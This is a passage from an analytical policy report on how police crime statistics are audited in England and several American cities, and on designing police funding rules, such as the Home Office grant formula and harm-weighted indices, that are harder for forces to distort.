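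Audits can cost less if each force audits itself and outsiders recheck part of its sample, as federal reviewers do with SNAP cases. Some forces already audit themselves. Hampshire had recorded only 67 of the 112 crimes in HMIC's sample of its incidents. The office of the elected commissioner who oversees the force later promised, in response to a national report, to monitor the force's audits of random samples (Hampshire PCC, 2025). The commissioner planned to publish the results inside the force, which helps managers more than outsiders who want to know whether to trust the figures.

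### Regular audits and the lost quality mark

England's experience suggests that audits can improve crime recording, at least while they last. HMIC compared police records with the crimes that respondents to the national victimisation survey said they had reported to the police. Until 1999, police recorded about 50 to 60 per cent of comparable reported crimes. The government introduced a national recording standard in 2002, and the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, carried out four audits between 2003 and 2007. The recorded share had passed 90 per cent by 2004, but after the audits stopped it fell to about 70 per cent in 2012–13.

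HMIC thought the end of the audits had probably contributed to the decline. The timing fits, but every force lost its audits at once, so there is no comparison group. The new standard may also have lost its effect as officers grew used to it. The share then rose to 81 per cent in 2013–14, when Parliament and HMIC were both investigating. The rise is consistent with forces recording more carefully when they expect checks, although in Gibilisco and Horz's model, making figures harder to fake can sometimes increase faking.

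In January 2014, before HMIC reported, the official statistics regulator withdrew its National Statistics quality mark from the police figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publishes report on the quality of police recorded crime statistics* attributes this to an assessment that found the underlying data might not be reliable. The government continued to publish the figures without the mark. According to Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*, one of the conditions for regaining it was telling users more about how police revise their records.

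Recording has improved a lot since then, and later inspections put the share of crimes recorded above 90 per cent. Humpherson (2024), director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote in *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics* that forces had made "significant improvements" and that he had more confidence in the data, but the figures still lacked accreditation at the time. The regulator's full review, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), called weak Home Office oversight of the data a significant risk and asked for changes before any reassessment. In August 2025 the inspectorate brought together findings from its recent inspections and made three more recommendations, according to the Suffolk PCC's *Response to HMICFRS’ report* (2025).

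Better recording also distorts the trend. If a force recorded 81 per cent of reported crimes in one year and 92 per cent in a later one, its count would rise by 14 per cent even if the number of reported crimes stayed the same.

In July 2022 the regulator suspended the accreditation of the survey that analysts use to check police figures. The Office for National Statistics had requested the suspension because fewer people were responding and a shorter period of data collection had affected the estimates. In May 2024 neither of the country's two main measures of crime was accredited.

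### New York's auditors and the 2013 committee

New York's police department has long audited itself. According to The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*, one team visited every precinct unannounced twice a year, compared 300 complaints with the official records and telephoned some of the victims. A second unit checked whether each report's crime category matched its narrative. Outside researchers judged the statistics trustworthy, but they did not watch the auditors draw their samples or test the accuracy of the sampling.

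In 2011, after Adrian Schoolcraft's recordings and the first survey of retired commanders, Commissioner Ray Kelly asked three former federal prosecutors to review this system. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports that they called the department's audits robust and professional, but found that its published figures did not account for the errors its auditors had discovered among minor offences. The committee applied those error rates to all minor offences to estimate how many serious crimes the city had missed. For 2009, it added 619 felony assaults to an official total of more than 16,000. It also added more than 2,000 grand larcenies, according to Morganteen (2013).

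| Change in New York, 2009 to 2010 | Official figures | Committee's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

All four corrections make the trend look worse, but each is smaller than one percentage point, and none turns a fall into a rise. The missing felony assaults were less than 4 per cent of the total. On this evidence, downgrading distorted New York's figures in those two years without seriously misleading anyone about the trend. However, the estimates are based on complaints that officers had filed, so they leave out any robbery that an officer refused to write up, and Schoolcraft had recorded supervisors encouraging such refusals.

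The committee had limited independence. Kelly chose its members, it could not compel testimony, and it relied on information from the department. It reported that the officers and commanders it interviewed had not felt pressure to manipulate reports. John Eterno, the retired captain who had surveyed his former colleagues, replied that the interviewees came from four precincts the department had picked. If he was right, the interviews are weak evidence about the rest of the city, though his objection does not affect the error rates.

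### Announcing a fall before the audit

New York's current auditors regularly find missing crimes, but usually after the police department has announced its figures. In *Crime is mostly down in NYC*, Lane (2026) reports that the department announced a 3.4 per cent fall in major crime for the second quarter of 2025. It later added more than 900 crimes, which reduced the fall to 0.5 per cent. An analysis for Vital City of 95 monthly reports issued between 2018 and 2025 found that the department had later revised every one upwards, by 2.7 per cent on average.

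Many revisions are legitimate, as when detectives change an assault to a homicide because a shooting victim dies weeks later. But comparing a new count with an old one that has already been corrected is misleading. Vital City notes that each monthly release includes an updated figure for the year before. If crime is flat and auditors eventually add 2.7 per cent to every month's count, each first release will show a fall of about 2.6 per cent. For subway crime, which the department revised upwards by 11.2 per cent in 2025, the false fall would be about 10 per cent.

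The department could fix this without identifying dishonest officers, either by comparing first counts only with other first counts or by waiting for later revisions. The FBI now waits three months to release its monthly figures so that they can settle. Eterno also wants New York to have an outside auditor, as public companies do. The department would not discuss that idea, but said that hundreds of officials from independent units already examined some 300,000 complaints.

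### Other American audits

The FBI's auditors visit each state's crime reporting programme about once every three years and compare a sample of local incident reports with the data that agencies submitted. This catches departments that misunderstand the federal categories. It is much less likely to catch a department that writes a false report or none at all, because the auditors work from the department's own paperwork.

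The Chicago Office of Inspector General compared the narratives in a sample of assault reports from 2012 with the categories police had assigned, and found that 3.1 per cent were misclassified. It also found that police had left out 24 per cent of victim offences in the sample because they counted an attack on several people as one offence, when the rules required one for each victim. That error could occur without anyone falsifying a report, and an audit that checked only for downgrading would have missed it.

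The New Orleans Office of Inspector General chose to audit robbery because the city's 2012 figure was 46 per cent lower than that of 24 other high-crime cities. Starting with a suspicious figure is a sensible use of a small budget, but auditors who do this should not apply the error rate they find to other crimes, because they chose the category where they expected the most errors.

In Washington, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, which did not estimate an error rate, recommended that the police do five things:

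- set up a permanent, independent unit to review crime reports
- control who can edit reports in the records system
- update the policies on classifying and reporting crime
- regularly assess the risk of inaccurate crime reports
- check every year whether policies are out of date

The department expected its new review branch to be fully working by the start of 2027. It refused to make the comparison with emergency calls, which was part of the first recommendation. The inspectors replied that they had never proposed treating an operator's label as a legal category, and they asked the department to reconsider.

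The inspectors have the better argument. HMIC started from calls and found that 19 per cent of reported crimes had gone unrecorded. If it had read only existing crime records, it would have found that 96 per cent were in the right category and missed the unrecorded crimes. Washington's new branch will also sit in the police chief's office, so it will be separate from the district commanders but not from the chief, who has to defend the city's figures.

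Dallas began to consider the same questions in November 2026. Focal News' *Dallas Launches Audit of Violent Crime Data After Auditor Flags Possible Misreporting* (2026) reports that the city auditor had learned of possible inaccuracies in the violent crime figures while the police chief was publicising a fall in violent crime. A council committee voted to keep an audit in the city's plans. Dallas police Major Steve Bishop acknowledged that officers had downgraded some offences, such as aggravated robberies, but said the problem was not extensive.

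The audit's official question is whether the city has controls to ensure that the statistics it sends to the FBI are accurate. An auditor could fully answer that question without counting downgraded crimes. Council member Cara Mendelsohn wants the audit to find out whether officers are downgrading offences, which requires rereading reports. An audit focused on the FBI's figures could also miss some downgrading. Texas law distinguishes robbery from aggravated robbery, but the FBI counts both as robbery. Recording an aggravated robbery as a robbery would therefore not change the federal total, although recording a robbery as a theft would. The city expects the audit to finish during its current financial year.

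### Matching two sets of records

An auditor can avoid rereading reports if someone outside the police has recorded the same events. Connecticut's state troopers recorded their traffic stops in a database meant to detect racial profiling, while the court system separately received the tickets. University researchers compared the two records and reported in 2023 that at least 25,966 tickets in the troopers' data from 2014 to 2021 were probably false or inaccurate. The courts had received no matching ticket for any of them. Some troopers had earlier invented tickets to look more productive.

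Matching takes little work once the researchers have both sets of records, and it can cover every case instead of a sample. But it can't distinguish typing errors from fabricated records, because a genuine ticket may have no match if a trooper enters the wrong date or badge number. A later outside investigation cleared many of the troopers whom the audit had flagged and attributed much of the discrepancy to carelessness. The matching showed that the data were bad, but investigators had to examine individual cases to find out why.

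The same method can estimate crimes that police missed. Suppose hospitals in a city treat 200 stabbing victims in a year, and 150 of them appear in police records, which list 450 stabbing victims in all. If police recorded three quarters of the hospital's cases, they probably recorded about three quarters of the total:

$$\text{true total} \approx \frac{450 \times 200}{150} = 600$$

The estimate of 600 assumes that victims who go to hospital are no more likely than others to appear in police records. They probably are more likely, because their wounds are worse and hospital staff may call the police, so the true total would be above 600. Privacy law also limits who can see medical records, and a police department that controls access to its own data can refuse to take part.

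### Decoy victims

None of these methods would have caught the counter clerk who ignored a stolen handbag, because the clerk made no record. Sending in someone posing as a victim would catch such a clerk. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues used this method in an experiment on police reform in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police often turned complainants away. Their field staff took invented complaints to police stations and noted whether officers agreed to register a case, so the researchers could measure police behaviour without relying on police figures.

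Decoys test whether officers agree to record a complaint in the first place, which an audit of documents cannot do. They also give officers a reason to treat every complainant properly, since any of them might be a decoy. But auditors would need 400 visits to measure a refusal rate of 15 per cent with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Decoys can describe a stolen phone convincingly but cannot easily fake a stab wound or a history of domestic abuse. And because reporting a false crime is usually an offence, auditors need permission from senior officials, who could warn the stations.

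### Software that reads police reports

Outsiders can find misclassified crimes using the narratives alone. In 2014, *Los Angeles Times* reporters read summaries of crimes that Los Angeles police had classed as minor and found nearly 1,200 violent crimes among one year's reports. They then trained a program on the cases they had checked to recognise the language of serious assaults, such as mentions of knives and stabbings, and ran it on older records. In 2015 they estimated that police had recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor ones between 2005 and 2012.

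Software that looks for misclassified crime reports misses some errors and flags some correct reports, and these mistakes matter more when misclassification is rare. Suppose 10,000 reports are filed as minor assaults and 3 per cent of them, about the rate that auditors found in Chicago, should have been filed as serious. If the software catches 90 per cent of those 300 but also flags 5 per cent of the 9,700 correctly filed reports, it flags 270 real errors and 485 false ones. The total of 755 is about two and a half times the true number of misclassified reports.

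An analyst who knows the software's error rates can correct for them. If $q$ is the share of reports it flags, $d$ the share of real errors it catches and $f$ the share of correct reports it flags by mistake, the true share of errors is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

which here gives (0.0755 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 3 per cent. But the answer depends heavily on $f$, which someone has to measure by hand. If reviewers estimate it from 400 correct reports, its margin of error is about two points, and the estimate of $p$ could be anything from 0.5 to 5.4 per cent. Simply reading 400 reports chosen at random would give 3 per cent with a margin of 1.7 points, which is more precise and needs no software.

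The program is more useful for choosing which reports to read. Reviewers who check the 755 flagged reports will find 270 of the 300 errors. They would have to read about 9,000 randomly chosen reports to find as many. They should also read some unflagged reports to look for errors the program missed. Modern language models can read a large city's reports quickly, so an audit now mainly requires reviewers' time and labelled examples for testing the program.

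Even software that read crime reports perfectly would have only the officer's account, and officers who learn which words trigger a flag can avoid them. A department that runs its own software can also set it to flag fewer cases or change it from year to year. An outside auditor would need the original narratives, the software's settings and the log of later edits, and would still have to call some of the victims.

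## Designing funding rules that are harder to distort

An auditor can catch an officer who records a robbery as a theft, but will find nothing wrong when a small district has a lucky year or a drug count rises because the chief sent more patrols. The last two problems come from the rule that sets funding from the figures, so the funder has to change that rule.

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence so far |
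|---|---|---|
| Random error | Average several years and shrink scores towards the mean | Tested as a correction in road safety, not as a way to fund police |
| Extreme values | Cap the reward | English hospital targets worked roughly this way and did good, but without an uncapped scheme for comparison |
| Changed causes | Pay by predictors the agency cannot alter | In use for English and Welsh police since 2006, with no comparison group |
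| Gaming | Make the measures secret, random, varied or after the fact | Mostly proposals |
| Neglect of unmeasured work | Weaken the reward | Economic theory, with mixed indirect evidence |
| Trivial cases counting as much as serious ones | Weight crimes by harm | Published indices, with little evidence on how police respond |
| Police counting their own results | Give the count to independent statisticians | In use in Victoria, with little evidence that recording improved |

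### Averages and caps

In the earlier example of noisy districts, a funder should have treated only a fifth of any recorded change in crime as real. If it instead compared one three-year average with the next, it could treat about 43 per cent as real, assuming that chance variation is independent from year to year and that true changes between the periods are no larger than before. The federal JAG grant already uses three-year averages. However, averages are slow to reflect real changes. If robbery doubles in a town, only a third of the rise will show in its three-year average after a year.

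Shrinking scores, by contrast, can be unfair to individual districts. A small district that really cut crime by 20 per cent would get credit for only 4 per cent, the best guess for districts like it. Sparrow prefers long-term trends and comparisons with similar communities. He points out that a force can achieve large yearly falls only if it first let crime get out of control, so paying for falls does not reward forces that stop problems early.

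A cap limits how much an agency can earn from an extreme figure. If a ministry pays £100,000 for each percentage point fall in recorded crime, a district that loses half its records will collect £5 million. If the ministry caps payment at 10 points, the district will collect £1 million, the same as one that actually cut crime by 10 per cent. The ministry still pays for a false fall, but it pays less, and no district gains by exaggerating beyond the cap.

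Manheim suggests using a metric as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise, but notes that agencies may stop improving once they reach the standard, and that a limit can itself become a target. He gives the example of airlines, which tried to schedule crews up to the legal maximum on working hours. Attaching a large payment to a standard also creates a cliff like the ones in the SNAP rules. A payment that rises gradually and then levels off avoids this.

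### Paying by predictors in England and Wales

The Home Office divides most of the central grant for the 43 local police forces in England and Wales by a formula that estimates how much work each force should expect from the kind of area it covers. The formula does not use recorded crime because, according to the Home Office's *Police grant report (England and Wales) 2026 to 2027 (accessible)* (2026), forces record crime differently and paying by recorded crime would create perverse incentives.

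The calculation has three main steps.

1. Statisticians split the money between 11 kinds of police work, including seven groups of crimes, traffic and special events such as football matches. Work that takes up more police time gets more money. A separate amount goes to thinly populated areas.
2. They predict each force's share of each kind of work from social and demographic data, such as unemployment, overcrowding, student housing and the density of bars.
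3. They adjust for local wages and rents.

Leaving out factors that are the same for every force, a force's share is proportional to

$$\left[P\,(14.14 + T) + 0.74\,D\right] \times A$$

where $P$ is its resident population, $D$ its daytime population, $A$ the cost adjustment and $T$ the sum of its top-ups for predicted work. Lone-parent households, for example, appear in three of the seven crime top-ups, with weights that add up to 42.6. If they made up 8 per cent of an area's households instead of 6 per cent, $T$ would rise by 0.85, or about 6 per cent of the basic amount per resident. An officer who wrote up an extra robbery, or hid one, would not change the grant at all.

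The predictors only need to correlate with crime, not cause it, as long as nobody acts on them to get money. A chief constable can't increase the number of lone-parent households, for example. In its *Guide to the police allocation formula* (2026), the Home Office explains that rural areas get more for traffic work because they tended to have more road accidents, not because being rural necessarily causes them. But past police behaviour could still affect the weights. If forces in student areas once recorded burglary unusually carefully, the formula may still give student housing too much weight.

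### A formula frozen since 2013

The Home Office last ran the formula for 2013–14. Since then it has given every force the same percentage change in core grant each year, regardless of changes in the population each force serves. The shares set in 2013–14 still determine about £9.7 billion of the £10.8 billion in the main grant settlement for 2026–27. Many of the formula's inputs were already old in 2013, since the figures for lone parents, student housing and commuting come from the 2001 census.

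Suppose two police forces each serve a million residents and receive £100 million. One area's population grows by 15 per cent while the other's stays the same, and both forces get a 10 per cent funding increase. The first now has about £96 per resident and the second £110. Police Professional's *Meeting policing commitments will require ‘significant savings and productivity improvements’, says NAO* reports that the National Audit Office found this pattern in practice, with government funding per person generally falling in areas with growing populations. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the funding formula "hopelessly out-dated" and reported that funding per head had fallen by nearly 12 per cent since 2015 in Bedfordshire and Warwickshire.

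A needs formula is supposed to produce differences in funding, so unequal grants are not a fault in themselves. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner (2015) complained that grants ranged from more than £160 per resident in places such as Merseyside to less than £90 in Surrey. The stronger complaint is that nobody can tell how much of today's difference reflects today's need. When a force's share of funding is frozen, it is almost impossible to game because nothing the force does can change it, but it also can't respond when the need for policing changes.

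Governments have found the formula hard to replace because any new one would take money from some forces. The Police Foundation's *A question of fairness?* recounts how the Home Office consulted on a new model in 2015 and abandoned it. A parliamentary report called this "a shambolic end to a poorly managed process", according to a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2016).

The current government promised another review in its police reform White Paper of January 2026. In February, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the review would wait until the reforms were under way, so that the new formula would fit the new force structures. Ten days later, when asked which financial year the formula would start in, Jones gave no date.

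Those structures were still undecided in November. *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (Shaw, 2026) reports that ministers had received but not published a review thought to recommend fewer than a dozen forces. Elected police commissioners were asking the prime minister to stop the mergers, and one of the main obstacles was evening out funding between merging forces. On 18 November the Home Secretary announced about 200 local police commands but, according to *Future of Wales’s four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul* (Mansfield, 2026), left open what would happen to existing force boundaries in Wales. A new formula therefore seems at least a few years away.

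The government has been quicker to drop a payment that depended on a number that forces could control. In 2025–26 it set aside £376.8 million to maintain officer numbers, and forces had to meet headcount targets in return for funding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Provisional Police Grant Report (England and Wales) 2025-26* (2024). Such a rule gives forces a reason to keep officers in desk jobs that civilians would do better or more cheaply. Jones said the government would abolish these targets from 2026–27.

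### Measures that agencies cannot predict

Some funders want to reward results, which the police formula isn't designed to do. Manheim proposes four ways to make such rewards harder to game. He reports no trials of them, and each would make the rewards less fair or less clear.

Funders can keep the metric secret. An agency that knows the goal but not the metric has to guess what will count, and its best strategy may be to pursue the goal itself. Examiners do something similar when they write new questions each year. But a police force that loses money under a secret rule can't check or challenge the decision. Secrecy also doesn't last, because agencies can work out the metric from which of them get funded, and officials whose own success depends on the results may leak it.

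*Random measures.* Suppose a ministry has four measures and picks one at random at the end of the year to decide a £1 million bonus. A force that can fake only one of them gains £250,000 on average from doing so, which may not be worth the risk. A force that honestly improves on only one measure also gains just £250,000 on average, so the method works best when real improvement shows up in several measures and faking in only one. The draw can also give different amounts to two forces with equally good records. But a ministry that assigned different measures to different forces at random could find out which measures worked.

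*Varied measures.* When funding depends on many measures, an agency can't as easily satisfy the funder by distorting one. It is also under less pressure to neglect whatever the funder left out. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science and art count for nothing. But extra measures help little if the same trick distorts all of them, as when pupils cheat in every test. Manheim's main objection is to the added complexity, which becomes unfair when a police force can't tell why it lost money or what it should do differently.

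The funder can wait until the results are in to decide how much weight some measures get, and can discard a burglary count if trespass rose suspiciously as burglary fell. But this lets officials choose weights that favour their friends. Manheim suggests letting an outside party set the weights by a published process, or announcing in advance that a lottery will set them. Another drawback is that agencies don't find out which measures count until it is too late to act on that information.

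Varied measures look the most practical for police funding. Manheim says that public authorities face a higher standard of fairness, and a council would be unlikely to accept its police losing £1 million under a rule it was not allowed to read. Secret and after-the-fact methods suit audits better than funding rules. Police inspectors used an after-the-fact method in 2014, when they sampled a period that had ended before they announced the inspection.

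### How strong the reward should be

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why an employer may do best to pay a flat salary even when part of the job is easy to measure. If the rest can't be measured, and the two parts compete for the worker's effort, rewarding the measurable part draws effort away from the other.

Suppose a detective spends $a$ hours a week solving burglaries, which the force counts, and $b$ hours visiting victims of domestic abuse, which it does not. The detective values both jobs, but each extra hour is more tiring than the last, and an hour on one job makes the other harder too. With a bonus of $r$ for each hour's worth of burglary work, the detective chooses the hours that maximise

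$$15(a + b) + ra - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}ab$$

which gives $a = 10 + \tfrac{4}{3}r$ and $b = 10 - \tfrac{2}{3}r$. Suppose also that the public needs both jobs done, so that the value of the work is $a \times b$.

| Bonus | Hours on burglary | Hours on visits | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 112 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 108 |
| 9 | 22 | 4 | 88 |
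| 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because it leads a detective to work longer hours. A bonus that grows too large does harm, but a funder who sees only the burglary figures will think every increase is working.

The result depends on the two jobs competing for the detective's effort. Without the last term in the formula, the detective would spend 15 hours on visits whatever the bonus. A force could therefore give the two jobs to different people and pay a bonus only to the burglary squad. The argument also assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus, since otherwise a flat salary would buy no work.

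Evidence from earlier cases is mixed. American cities that relied more on fines solved fewer violent crimes, as the theory predicts. But English police under pressure to cut robbery did not let burglary rise, and hospitals that shortened waiting lists did not treat fewer emergencies. So the theory is a good reason to check for neglected work and start with small rewards, but not to assume that every target causes neglect.

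### Weighting crimes by harm

England's offences-brought-to-justice target gave a cannabis warning the same value as a murder conviction. A harm-weighted index avoids this by multiplying the number of each offence by a measure of its seriousness:

$$H = \sum_i w_i n_i$$

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, developed by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues, weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point. Statistics Canada has published a similar index since 2009, with weights based on the sentences courts actually impose.

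Suppose a district has 1,000 thefts weighted at 2 days each, 50 robberies at 365 and two murders at 5,475. Its index is 31,200 days. Preventing one robbery lowers the index as much as preventing about 180 thefts, which makes the index a better guide to what the public wants than a plain count. But recording a robbery as a theft also lowers the index by 363 days, while it would leave a plain count unchanged.

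The index is also much noisier than the plain count. If crimes occur independently, the standard deviation due to chance is about 3 per cent for the count and about 26 per cent for the index, mostly because of the two murders. Harm weighting therefore helps with trivial cases but worsens the problems of random error and downgrading. It suits large forces and averages over several years.

### Independent statisticians

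In 2011 the ombudsman in Victoria, Australia, criticised the police for releasing favourable and incomplete crime figures shortly before a state election. The state later set up a Crime Statistics Agency, separate from the police, which began publishing the figures in 2015. An independent body can fix publication dates and definitions in advance, so a police chief can't choose a favourable month to announce. It could also stop New York's practice of comparing a preliminary count with a corrected one.

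However, Victoria's agency counts what police officers enter in their own database. In England, the Office for National Statistics was already publishing the crime figures when inspectors found that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes. Having an independent agency compile the figures prevents police from manipulating the final count, but audits are still needed to check how officers record crimes in the first place.

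### The 2026 performance framework

The British government's grant formula for police forces does not use performance results. The Home Office's *Police Performance Framework*, published in January 2026, sets out dozens of measures for judging forces but attaches no grant money to them. Some are headline measures, and the others are for monitoring, partly to guard against perverse incentives.

The inspectorate combines these figures with its own inspections to place each force at one of four levels. Police Professional's *Every force assigned a performance level under new HMICFRS system* (2026) reports that the first results, from July, put 29 forces at Level One, where no intervention is needed, 13 at Level Two, Lincolnshire at Level Three and none at Level Four. Forces at higher levels get help from specialist teams, and proposed powers would let the Home Secretary intervene if a force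 persistently fails. Chiefs' careers are therefore still at stake, which was enough to distort the figures in Washington.

The framework handles changed causes much better than the targets of the 2000s did. The Home Office says it would welcome a rise in recorded crime if victims had become more willing to report, and it plans to compare police figures with the national survey. But the framework uses the survey, including its questions about trust in the police, only for England and Wales as a whole. If recorded domestic abuse rises by 20 per cent in one force, the survey can't show whether abuse or reporting went up there.

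Some headline measures also count volumes where a rate would be safer. One aim is to reduce the number of cases of violence against women and girls in which the victim does not support further action. Suppose a force gets 1,000 reports and 400 victims withdraw support. If the force then earns more trust and gets 1,300 reports, of which 455 end with the victim withdrawing, the headline number gets worse even though the share falls from 40 to 35 per cent. The framework includes the share, but only as a monitoring measure.

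The main response targets are standards to meet rather than totals to maximise, which limits the pressure to push figures to extremes. One standard is that forces answer 90 per cent of emergency calls within 10 seconds. But a call answered after 11 seconds counts the same as one answered after five minutes, and the median wait, which is used for monitoring, would not show the difference because it depends only on the middle value. The framework has no rule for distinguishing real changes from chance variation, although the group that reviews the levels meets three times a year and some figures are monthly.

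It guards against gaming by combining variety with human judgement. Sparrow would probably approve of the variety, since he points out that a pilot needs at least seven kinds of information to tell whether the plane is about to stall, and that no cockpit dial is a performance indicator. Inspectors can also find failings that a table of outcomes would not explain. By September they had not rated any of the first 13 forces in a new round of inspections as good at investigating crime, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026).

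The weakest measure is probably the response time for the most urgent incidents, known as Grade 1. Forces should reach 90 per cent of these within 15 minutes in towns and 20 minutes in rural areas. They report their own results voluntarily while the Home Office develops common data standards. A force that gave its slowest cases a lower grade would improve its score without reaching anyone sooner, and the framework doesn't measure how many calls forces put in each grade. Publishing those numbers and having inspectors regrade a sample of calls would make such downgrading much easier to detect.
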